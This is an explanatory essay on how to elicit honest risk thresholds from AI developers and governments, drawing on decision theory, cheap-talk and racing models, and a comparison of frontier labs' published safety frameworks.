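# Eliciting honest risk thresholds from AI developers and governments

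## What a risk threshold is and what would make a stated one honest

A risk threshold is a level of risk, expressed as the probability and severity of a harm, above which an actor would change what it is doing. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear power stations have used such limits for decades, but the practice is new in artificial intelligence. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies that build advanced AI models committed to set out thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable unless the companies reduced them, and 27 governments and the European Union signed a statement with a similar aim. The risks usually at issue are cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, the acquisition of biological weapons and the loss of human control over AI systems. A month after the summit, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung observed in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that AI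 companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept.

The obvious way to find such a limit is to ask, "At what probability of an AI catastrophe would your organisation stop training its next model?" But this question leaves so much open that if a chief executive answered "one per cent", the answer would sound candid and still be consistent with almost anything the organisation did later.

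### What the question leaves open

The probability a respondent gives depends on what they count as a catastrophe, which could be anything from fifty deaths to human extinction. California and New York set a fairly low bar in their AI safety laws, which *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) summarises as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars of damage. A respondent with human extinction in mind should name a far smaller probability. The number also depends on how many routes to harm it covers. Koessler and colleagues give the example of rocket launches, where American regulators once applied a limit of 30 in a million to each of three dangers (debris, toxic release and blast) and later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The overall strictness barely changed, even though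 the stated figure more than tripled. A respondent must also decide whether to count only harm the model causes directly or also hardship among workers it displaces.

A risk threshold also needs a time period. A constant risk of 1 per cent a year compounds to about 9.6 per cent over a decade. Aviation regulators measure risk per flight-hour and nuclear regulators per reactor-year. For AI, Koessler and colleagues think twelve months might suit the business cycle, but they point out that a biological weapon can take several years to develop, in which case it would fall outside that period.

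A bigger ambiguity is whether a threshold limits total risk or marginal risk, which is the risk an action adds compared with what would happen without it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a catastrophe over five years is 5 per cent if a company stops and 5.4 per cent if it trains. A 1 per cent limit on total risk would require the company to stop, while the same limit on marginal risk would let it carry on. Koessler and colleagues prefer marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger such as cybercrime, but they find it unclear whether to compare against a world without current AI systems or one that already contains rivals' models. Developers have not settled on a baseline. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, report comparisons with human performance, earlier states of the world, a company's own previous model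 and competitors' models. They warn that when the baseline keeps moving, absolute risk can rise across the industry undetected. A developer could stay within its marginal limit for ten models in a row and still reach a total risk it would never have accepted in one step.

A risk threshold affects a decision only when someone compares it with an estimate of the actual risk, so it matters whose estimate is used. Two executives can both set a threshold of 1 per cent, yet one proceeds because she estimates the current risk at 0.1 per cent and the other stops because he estimates it at 20 per cent.

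It is also unclear how long a "stop" would last. In ordinary risk management, an organisation that exceeds its threshold adds safety measures, estimates the risk again and proceeds once the estimate has come down. That may take a fortnight or much longer. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of how Anthropic, his employer, rewrote its safety policy, Holden Karnofsky (2026) thought that securing its models against state-backed thieves on the expected timetable might have meant pausing development for years. People who picture a short stop are likely to name a lower probability than people who picture a long one.

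This version of the question closes most of these gaps: "Suppose your risk team estimates that training the next model would add X percentage points to the chance that, within five years, an event caused by that model kills more than 10,000 people. At what X would your board halt the run until the estimate fell below it?" The question is awkward, and the respondent still has to guess what the board would do.

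### Risk thresholds and their substitutes

Most of what developers call thresholds are capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger safeguards or a halt. Developers use them as stand-ins for risk thresholds. Until February 2026, for example, one of Anthropic's was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. That description doesn't specify a harm or its probability. Governments have also used compute thresholds, which are based on the number of calculations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ operations. Koessler and colleagues would use compute thresholds only as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look.

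A red line is a capability or behaviour that an actor regards as unacceptable regardless of safeguards. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace the idea to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, whose drafters chose to ban the weapons rather than mitigate their risks. Policy circles use the term more loosely. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), for example, uses it for thresholds of unacceptable risk from particular uses, behaviours or capabilities.

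Risk tolerance is, for most purposes, another name for a risk threshold. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a level of risk that an actor should not exceed. Its example is a chance of at most 10 per cent a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The framework distinguishes the tolerance from the test scores that warn of danger and from the measurements that show whether safeguards work. Once a developer sets the tolerance and the score at which it will act, these determine the minimum strength of the safeguards.

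The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* says that these terms have no universally accepted definitions, and Koessler and colleagues found that OpenAI had used "risk thresholds" for levels it described only in terms of what a model can do. Anyone who asks a developer for its risk threshold may therefore be given a capability threshold, even if neither side intends to mislead.

The substitution has a practical reason, which is that a company can test whether a model finds software vulnerabilities but not how likely that ability is to cause harm. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the worst outcomes are rare by nature. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might misuse them. Jackson and colleagues rightly call capabilities sources of risk, not risks in themselves. How much harm follows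 depends on who gets the model and how well the targets defend themselves.

Anterola and colleagues show what a translation from capability to risk would require. For each route to harm they multiply the expected number of attempts a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm of each success, and then subtract the same product for a world without the AI system:

added harm = (N₁ × P₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

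In an invented example, attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, 1 per cent succeed, and each success does $10 million of damage, for a total of $100 million. If a model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 2 per cent, the total becomes $300 million, so the model has added $200 million. This result must then be scaled for how the developer releases the model, because anyone can copy and modify published weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), whereas a company can restrict access to a model on its own servers. One capability threshold therefore corresponds to several levels of risk. The procedure yields a figure for cyberattacks, though Anterola and colleagues stress that their inputs are illustrative. They found too little evidence to produce a figure for biological weapons.

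Given these difficulties, Koessler and colleagues propose a sensible compromise in which companies set a risk threshold, use it to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. Developers have largely skipped the first step. Ziosi and colleagues find that capability thresholds are still the usual way of deciding what risk is acceptable. Campos and colleagues say that developers set their risk tolerance implicitly, through the safeguards they choose, so most outsiders cannot tell what it is.

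### Stated and operative thresholds

The stated threshold is the level of risk an actor gives when asked, or writes in a policy. The operative threshold is the level at which it would change its plans despite the sacrifice involved, by pausing training, withholding or restricting a model or, in the case of a government, imposing a binding limit. If a company states a threshold of 1 per cent but an outsider sees it continue training at 5 per cent, the outsider knows that the two thresholds differ. They can differ for three distinct reasons.

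The company may never have formed a threshold. On the evidence above, most AI developers had not done so in 2024 and 2025, at least for probabilities of harm. Someone at such a company who has to give a number will make one up on the spot, and pressing them harder to be candid will only make them do so faster. Concrete scenarios, defined quantities and time to reconsider would help them work out a view.

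A developer may also have a threshold that changes with circumstances, most obviously with what its rivals do. In one documented case, Anthropic's earlier policy implied that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, while a footnote allowed it to relax its safeguards if competitors did not match them. Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, has since said that he does not think the long slowdown it implied would have been a good idea for the company, and that whether a unilateral pause ever makes sense depends heavily on the state of the evidence and of politics. Williams and Freund (2026), in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, had already thought an actual pause unlikely. They fault Anthropic for letting readers believe the commitment was binding, and they note that others remember a firmer promise than the company now describes. Because the footnote was published, Anthropic seems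 to have presented a conditional threshold badly rather than concealed one. The remedy is to ask for the conditions along with the number, and to date the answer, because policies can change quickly. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between February and July of that year.

Karnofsky's account also suggests that the operative threshold may not be a single line. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections because it could no longer argue convincingly that its models' risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. An organisation that acts unless someone shows the risk is low will act long before one that waits for proof that it is high, even if both have the same numerical threshold. British nuclear regulators handle a related problem with two figures.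 They treat an annual risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, they take the cost of further reductions into account.

An actor is being dishonest only in the remaining case, where it has a threshold and conceals it. Better-defined questions will not help much here, so the questioner has to make it safer for the actor to tell the truth, or rely on what the actor does instead of what it says. An actor can also be dishonest about its risk estimate rather than its threshold. Koessler and colleagues warn that once a threshold governs decisions, a company gains from producing low estimates, and that the subject is uncertain enough for it to do so plausibly. A company that controls the measurement can therefore keep nominally to a threshold of "one per cent" indefinitely. According to Williams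 and Freund, Anthropic gave a version of this problem as one of its reasons for rewriting its policy, because the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a capability threshold had been crossed.

A stated threshold is honest, on this account, if the speaker believes it describes what the actor would do and discloses the conditions they know it depends on. An honest answer can still be wrong. "We have never settled on a number" is an honest answer, and it may be the most informative one that many organisations can give. A more awkward case is an executive who avoids settling on a number because it could later embarrass the company. The executive is not, strictly speaking, concealing anything, but will not welcome help with forming a view either.

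### One person answering for an organisation

An official can sincerely report a threshold that their company or state does not share. Karnofsky describes how Anthropic's staff understood one of the company's security standards in two ways. Some believed that the company was aiming to stop even sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing a model, and others believed that it had set a less demanding goal. Both groups could have answered an interviewer in good faith and given different answers. Karnofsky led the work on the policy, but he says at the start of his account that the views are his and not Anthropic's.

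An organisation's risk threshold depends as much on how it combines its members' views as on the views themselves. A board of five might have members who would privately stop training at probabilities of 0.1, 1, 2, 10 and 20 per cent. If a majority decides, the board stops when the risk passes 2 per cent. If any one member can block training, it stops at 0.1 per cent, and if stopping requires a unanimous vote, it stops at 20 per cent. An interviewer who spoke to only one member could misjudge the board's threshold by a factor of a hundred or more, even if that member answered honestly. Real procedures are more complicated. Under Anthropic's 2026 policy, when a decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, both the board and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve the report that justifies it.

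It therefore helps to ask an official separately at what level of risk they would want the organisation to stop, at what level its rules require it to stop, and at what level they expect it would actually stop. A safety lead might truthfully give three different figures. The figures are likely to differ more in government, because ministers, regulators and legislators hold different powers, and an election can replace the people who gave the answer.

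### Who wants the answer

Regulators have the most direct use for knowing whether a stated threshold is honest. Koessler and colleagues consider them the most legitimate actors to set risk thresholds, because the public bears harms that companies do not pay for. A regulator that plans to rely on companies' voluntary limits until it sets its own needs to know whether companies would keep to them. Anterola and colleagues cite a count by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found conditions for halting development in eight of twelve published safety policies. But written policies do not settle whether companies would comply, and companies often rely on internal tests that outsiders cannot check.

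The public's interest is different, because it bears a risk whose level others have chosen, and people cannot object to a level they haven't been told. Forecasters care less about what a company ought to accept than about what it will do. To predict whether a frightening test result would slow AI development, they need to know the operative threshold, and a stated threshold helps them only to the extent that it matches the operative one.

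Rival developers also want to know each other's thresholds, because a developer deciding whether to hold back a model has to guess when its competitors would do the same. Anterola and colleagues argue that if one company adopts triggers that are weaker or harder to check, the others come under pressure to follow.

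## Why a threshold depends on rivals and why actors misstate it

Consider an actor deciding whether to go ahead with a project that will either succeed, with a benefit of B, or end in a catastrophe, with a loss of L. Stopping is worth zero. If the probability of catastrophe is p, going ahead is worth, on average,

(1 − p) × B − p × L

which is more than zero as long as

p < B / (B + L)

The fraction on the right is the actor's risk threshold. If success is worth 1 unit and a catastrophe is worth −99, the threshold is 1 per cent. An actor who thinks the catastrophe is ten times as bad has a threshold of about 0.1 per cent.

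Doctors face a similar choice when they do not know whether a patient is ill and the treatment is dangerous. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) analyzes this choice and adds the option of a diagnostic test. The doctor withholds treatment when the disease is improbable, treats at once when it is very probable, and tests in between. A test is worth doing only if its result could move the estimated probability of disease across a threshold. Similarly, if no safety evaluation result would lead a developer to stop, the evaluations play no part in that decision, so it is worth asking the developer which result would.

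### The effect of a rival

With a rival in the picture, stopping is no longer worth zero. Suppose that if the actor stops, a rival goes ahead with probability 0.9, at a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that the actor gets only half the benefit if the rival succeeds. Stopping is then worth

0.9 × (0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 99) = −4.03

Going ahead is still worth 1 − 100p, which is better than −4.03 until p reaches about 5 per cent. The threshold has risen fivefold, although the actor's values have not changed. The same person can therefore sincerely answer 1 per cent when they picture deciding alone and 5 per cent when they picture the rival.

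The rival makes the actor accept five times as much total risk but only half as much marginal risk. If the actor stops, a 4.5 per cent chance of catastrophe remains (0.9 × 5 per cent), so going ahead at the new threshold adds only about half a percentage point. The actor accepts less marginal risk because it can now expect part of the benefit even if it stops. A company could truthfully describe this one position as "5 per cent" or "half a per cent".

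Some people in the industry do reason this way. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Elon Musk, founder of the developer xAI, has indicated that he is in the race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) because he believes it would happen without him. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could also come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. The calculation can produce a threshold that high. If the rival's risk were 20 per cent instead of 5, the actor's threshold would be about 18 per cent.

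*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives each of two competing states two thresholds, one for when the other state pauses and one for when it races. The paper holds the risk from racing at 15 per cent and asks how much harm a loss of control would have to do, compared with the value of winning safely, before a state preferred to pause. When the harm is great enough, both states pause whatever the other does. When it is small and the states are nearly level, both race even if they expect the race to end badly. In some cases the leader pauses but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. In another range, both states would prefer a joint pause, but each would race if it expected the other to. An official from a state in that range can't give a single threshold without first guessing what the other side will do.

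### What the rival example leaves out

The example assumes that the rival drops out if the actor goes ahead. Often both would go ahead, and then the threshold depends on whether their risks are correlated. Suppose the rival proceeds with probability 0.9 whatever the actor does, and the actor still gets the full benefit if nothing goes wrong. If the two projects fail independently, the actor's threshold falls to about 0.6 per cent, because its own risk now adds to the rival's instead of replacing it. If the same hidden flaw would ruin both projects, the threshold goes back up to 5 per cent, because going ahead adds little to a danger that exists anyway. Correlation alone changes the threshold ninefold, and few respondents will have thought about it.

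Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers the extreme correlated case, in which the rival is certain to go ahead and at the same risk as the actor. The expected loss is then the same whether or not the actor stops, so it does not affect the decision, and the actor goes ahead at any risk short of certainty, however terrible the catastrophe. Such an actor has no operative threshold, whatever threshold it states. Tan finds that a worse catastrophe only widens the range of conditions in which competitors deploy at an expected loss, and predicts that smaller disasters would not deter them either. These pessimistic conclusions assume that the race is already under way and that the actor cannot change the rival's speed.

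Stopping might instead persuade the rival to stop. If it cut the chance of the rival going ahead from 0.9 to 0.3, the threshold in the original example would drop from 5 per cent to 2.3 per cent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues conversely that racing makes opponents more likely to race and so may not serve an actor's own interests. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, work out when restraint can sustain itself. In their model, two profit-seeking firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, and in most versions it becomes more likely as the gap widens. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, they no longer race without limit, and each does best to hold back when the other does, even with no government to make them. At intermediate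 levels, either racing or restraint can sustain itself. One pair of firms in this middle range could therefore race while another pair, with the same values and the same view of the danger, holds back, purely because of what the firms in each pair expect of each other.

A rival can also raise the risk itself. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which each competitor's score is its capability minus the effort it puts into safety, and the highest score wins. Each competitor gains by cutting safety a little, which gives the others a reason to cut theirs.

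Some behavioural evidence suggests that position in the race matters, though it comes from a game and not from AI companies. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who had fallen behind chose unsafe development more often, and participants also reacted to their opponent's previous move. It would make sense to ask a developer for its threshold twice, once assuming it leads and once assuming it trails.

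Finally, the example treats the decision as a single event, but risks accepted for one model after another compound. *On extinction risk over time and AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes from this compounding that a limit has to be set now, with exceptions where AI reduces other extinction risks or where the alternative is worse than extinction. One commenter objected that a success might end the series by creating lasting protection against further risks. The threshold a respondent gives will depend on whether they see the next model as one gamble among many or as the last one.

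### How the value of wealth changes the acceptable risk

The values of B and L so far are made up. Real values are hard to estimate when success could mean enormous wealth and failure could mean extinction. Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) shows how much the result depends on the rate at which extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). When γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing however rich they already are. When γ is 2 or more, each doubling adds less than the one before, and wellbeing approaches a ceiling.

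In Jones's first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent annual risk of extinction. He values a year of life in the United States today at about six times a year's consumption. That multiple rises as people get richer, and society should keep using the AI until it reaches ten, the ratio of the growth rate to the risk. With γ at 1, this takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57 per cent and the cumulative risk of extinction has reached 4 per cent. With γ at 3, the acceptable risk is 2 per cent.

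If the annual risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the ratio falls to five. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should stop immediately whatever the value of γ. Jones says both risk figures are made up, but the drop from 40 years to none shows how sensitive a threshold can be to small disagreements about the danger.

His second model treats extinction as a one-off risk that society takes when it adopts the technology. It also considers two larger prizes, namely infinite consumption and a halving of the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. These are the highest risks of extinction worth accepting:

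| γ | 10% annual growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

In the bottom two rows, infinite wealth barely raises the acceptable risk, because people who are already well off have little to gain from more consumption. Longer lives raise it a great deal, because they directly offset the risk of death. Discounting the future less widens the gap. With γ at 3 and a much lower discount rate, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls to 0.9 per cent without longer lives and rises to 91 per cent with them.

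Two executives could therefore agree about the danger and AI's effect on growth, and still have thresholds of 35 and 1.9 per cent. Unless a questioner also asks what benefits the respondent expects, they can't tell whether someone who answers "30 per cent" is reckless or expects AI to double the human lifespan. Jones points out that poorer people should be readier to gamble because they have more to gain from growth.

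His calculation leaves out safety research that could lower the risk during a delay. It also counts a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, which many people would reject. And it describes what would be best for society if there were no rivals, whereas a company also weighs its own profits.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches a more permissive conclusion by counting only the interests of people who already exist. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. The comparison is somewhat persuasive for people who will otherwise die of old age. But it leaves out everyone who would never be born after a catastrophe, and anyone who cares about them should set a much lower threshold.

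### Why a costless answer carries little information

Even an actor that has worked out its threshold may not report it. Economists use the term cheap talk for a statement that costs nothing to make and that nobody can check. How much it conveys depends on how far the speaker and the listener want the same thing. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides *Cheap Talk*, the speaker can reveal everything if their interests coincide, but the listener learns nothing useful if their interests are directly opposed. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) analysed the cases in between and found that the speaker reveals only a range in which the truth lies.

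Suppose that a developer's true threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 per cent. The regulator wants to act on the true figure, but the developer wants it to act on a figure one point lower, so that the company seems more cautious than it is. If the regulator believed precise answers, every developer would understate its threshold by a point, and the regulator would learn to add the point back. The developer can still credibly say whether its threshold is below or above 7 per cent. If it says "below", the regulator acts on the middle of that range, 3.5 per cent, and if it says "above", the regulator acts on 8.5. A developer whose threshold is exactly 7 would like the regulator to act on 6, which is equally far from 3.5 and 8.5, so developers on either side of 7 have no reason to lie. With more than two ranges, some developers would have a reason to lie. If the developer wanted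 to seem 2.5 points more cautious than it is, even the two-range answer would not be credible.

A precise answer from an actor with something at stake is therefore less believable than a rough one. In this example, a listener can learn from an answer of "above 7 per cent" but not from "6.2 per cent".

Political scientists have studied the same problem in disputes that can lead to war. Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that a state cannot learn what an opponent would fight over simply by asking, because states can gain by misrepresenting their limits. They exaggerate their willingness to fight to deter challenges or win concessions, and they conceal it when openness would make them vulnerable or make them look like the aggressor. If a state sacrifices and risks nothing by making an announcement, its opponent should make the same demand whatever it hears, because a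 bluffing state would use the same words as a sincere one. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but German leaders had no way of knowing that, and it did little to change minds in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering" three days earlier.

### Which way the incentives push

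A low stated threshold makes an actor sound cautious, while a high one makes it sound determined to continue. Whether an AI actor might overstate or understate its threshold depends on who is listening and what they will do with the number.

A developer talking to regulators may have reason to understate or overstate its risk threshold. If it hopes to show that voluntary limits are enough, it will state a lower threshold than the one it actually uses. If it expects the regulator to write the figure into law, it will state a higher one to leave itself room. A questioner should therefore find out whether the respondent thinks the number could become binding.

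Investors mostly push a company's stated threshold up. They lose money if the company halts a model while competitors sell theirs, so a company raising funds would like a halt to seem unlikely. An investor worried about liability might prefer a lower threshold, but only for harms that would leave the company in business to pay damages. Staff who care about safety push the threshold down. Tan notes that several prominent safety researchers left leading AI companies in 2024, citing concerns that commercial deadlines were taking precedence over safety, and a company that wants to keep such people has reason to sound strict. Since investors and staff would both see any published figure, the company may prefer not to publish one.

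What a developer tells its rivals depends on what it wants from them. It should claim a high threshold if it wants to discourage them from racing, because they have little reason to try to outrun a competitor that never slows down. If it wants everyone to slow down together, it should state a low threshold and make it conditional on its rivals' thresholds, much as Anthropic's 2026 appeal to its competitors tied restraint to collective action.

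A government that wants to deter another state's AI project has reason to understate the risk it would tolerate from that project. Fudenberg and Koh cite proposals to sustain cooperation between the United States and China through the threat of sabotaging or destroying data centres. Under such a threat, the other side will hold back earlier if it expects a response at a 1 per cent risk than at 10 per cent. For its own projects, the same government may overstate the risk it would accept, to show that nobody can frighten it into falling behind. A government courting AI companies will also tend to overstate its tolerance or avoid naming a figure. Voters give it reason to state a lower tolerance, at least in the United States, where Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64 per cent of Americans said that superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

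An answer that goes against the speaker's interest deserves extra weight. A chief executive's statement that the company would halt at a 1 per cent risk is better evidence when made to investors than when made to safety researchers.

### What makes a statement credible

Fearon argues that a signal is informative only if sending it has drawbacks that would put off an actor who did not mean it. States can mobilise troops, sign alliances or make public promises that voters would punish them for breaking. A developer could similarly attach a penalty to its threshold. Suppose two developers both claim a threshold of 1 per cent, but one would continue training at risks of up to 5 per cent. If each is asked to deposit money that it would lose by training at a risk above 1 per cent, the sincere developer can agree without giving up anything it wanted. The other would have to forgo either the money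 or the training, so it may decline to make the deposit.

The penalty might have to be very large. In the rival example, an actor facing a risk just over 1 per cent does about 4 units better by going ahead than by stopping, so only a penalty worth more than four times the entire benefit of success would make it stop as promised. Making it stop would probably also be undesirable in that case, since the world would then face a 4.5 per cent risk instead of a 1 per cent one. A penalty on a single company makes most sense if its restraint persuades the rival to hold back too. A law that binds both companies avoids the problem, because neither has to fear that the other will take its place.

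Liability is another way to attach a cost. Tan finds that it can remove the incentive to deploy too early, but in a two-player model the liability must be at least twice the loss each player would suffer in a catastrophe. Tan accepts that liability could not be enforced after an existential catastrophe, so it would have to work as a deterrent beforehand. Tan would combine it with an agreement to share the winner's gains, which makes coming first less valuable.

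Outside verification limits what an actor can claim. Kartik, in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, describes cheap talk as one end of a continuum. At the other end, listeners can verify whatever the speaker discloses, so the speaker can withhold information but cannot lie. A risk threshold will never be fully verifiable, because it concerns what an actor would do in a situation that may not have arisen. But outsiders can check the test results, the rules for halting a training run and who has the power to invoke them. They would also need to see models before release. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide new capabilities for a time, restraint became harder to sustain, because a firm could build a larger lead before its rival could respond.

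A full pause on AI development is easier to verify than a limit on risk, but the risk limit is closer to what the public wants to know. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares what a regulator would have to observe under several rules. To enforce a full pause, the regulator has to confirm that nobody is using computing power to train or improve models. To enforce a limit on risk, it needs an estimate of the danger itself. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives the example of a limit that would allow each company at most a 1 per cent existential risk per month, as judged by outside assessors.

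Gan also shows how a developer could make a promise in good faith and then be unable to keep it. In a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, a developer promises to stay below a monthly risk ceiling and also to reach each new level of capability no more than twelve months late, so as not to lose its lead. It can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes, and nobody has measured that productivity. If productivity falls below that level, the developer has to break one of the promises, and someone who has asked only about the ceiling won't know which.

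Legal force makes a limit harder to abandon. A company can rewrite a voluntary policy, as Anthropic has repeatedly done, but cannot amend a statute on its own. Legal force constrains governments less, because they can repeal their own laws and no higher authority enforces their promises to each other. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, another LessWrong post, draws on Fearon's argument that states can fail to reach a settlement because neither can bind itself to keep it. According to the post, this problem contributes more than hidden information to the risk of a pre-emptive war over superintelligence.

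### The case for vagueness

A respectable argument against publishing any threshold is that others will go right up to it. In the simplest version of Fearon's model, a state that knows exactly what its opponent would fight over takes everything short of that. A government that announces it will intervene at a 5 per cent risk in effect tells developers that 4.9 per cent is allowed. A company's own product teams might treat a published limit the same way.

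Suppose a developer's gains rise in proportion to the risk it runs and vanish if the government intervenes. If it knows that the government will intervene at 5 per cent, it will go to just under 5. If it knows only that the limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 2 to 8 per cent, it does best to stop at 4. The uncertainty makes the developer more cautious, but at 4 per cent it also believes there is a one-in-three chance that it has already crossed the line. Fearon finds the same trade-off between states. In his model, two fully informed governments avoid war, but not knowing the opponent's limit can lead a rational government to run some risk of it.

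Vagueness therefore works best when crossing the line by mistake has mild consequences, such as a warning from a regulator and a chance to step back. It is much more dangerous when crossing the line might lead to an attack on a data centre. Vagueness also suits an actor that has no threshold but wants others to think it has one, and outsiders struggle to tell such an actor from one that is vague about a real threshold. An actor with a real threshold can leave it out of its public documents and still disclose it in confidence to someone who will not pass it on to those who would exploit it.

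## What developers and governments have put in writing

Published policies are the easiest evidence to get about risk thresholds, because anyone can read them and companies usually write them before a particular model is at stake. They also contain an imperfect answer to the earlier question of how much a training run would have to add to the chance of a disaster before an imaginary board halted it.

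OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to halting development if a model reaches a "Critical" level of cyberattack capability, until it has specified good enough safeguards. A model reaches this level if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets, given only a goal. A reader can't tell what probability of disaster this capability threshold corresponds to.

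### Four developers' frameworks

Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Meta (the owner of Facebook) and xAI have published broadly similar frameworks. The table compares the four companies' 2025 versions.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the company looks for | Abilities in biology and chemistry, cyberattack and AI self-improvement | Abilities in weapons, cyberattack, manipulation and AI research, and signs of misalignment | Ability to carry out specific attack scenarios | Help with weapons and cyberattacks; loss of control |
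| What triggers action | A "High" or "Critical" capability | A "critical capability level" | A model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | Risks that are "material and unjustifiable" |
| What follows | High: safeguards before release. Critical: a halt to development until OpenAI has specified safeguards | Stronger security and other safeguards, with a written case that the model is safe | A stop to development if safeguards fail | xAI "may temporarily" shut the system down |
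| Who decides | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group; the board can reverse the decision | An "appropriate governance function" | A leadership team | Unclear |
| Exceptions | Weaker safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them, on three conditions | Added risk may be judged relative to competitors | Abilities that attackers can already get elsewhere do not count | The response is optional |
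| Figures for harm | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | None | None | More than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion of damage |

None of the four gives a probability. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind associates its levels with a "heightened risk of severe harm" but does not define "heightened" or "severe". Meta aims to reduce risk to "moderate levels".

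xAI's figure looks like a risk threshold but is only half of one. It covers deaths and damage from weapons of mass destruction or from cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure, and so identifies the events that xAI wants to prevent. A company that would tolerate a 1 in 10 chance of such an event each year could adopt the same figure as a company that would tolerate 1 in a million. xAI gives no corresponding figure for loss of control.

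The companies can be more exact about capabilities. OpenAI would treat a model as Critical for self-improvement if it produced a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and kept that up for several months. But companies sometimes make their thresholds less exact when they revise them. Google DeepMind once gave a doubling of the rate seen from 2020 to 2024 as an example of dangerous acceleration in AI research. Version 3.0 of its framework refers only to "historical rates". xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft and removed them from the final text.

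OpenAI's promise to halt is the firmest of the four, but read literally, it lets the halt end once OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, which it could do by writing a standard. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI also requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, so a standard alone would not be enough. However, OpenAI itself judges whether the safeguards are sufficient.

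In April 2025, OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, reported preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model called Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattack. By then OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anyone who used the 2025 text to predict what OpenAI would do at the Critical level was relying on a document that OpenAI had expected to update before a model reached that level.

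Later in the year, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a stricter process. A model now needs one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it has access to, but it still doesn't define "sufficient" with a number.

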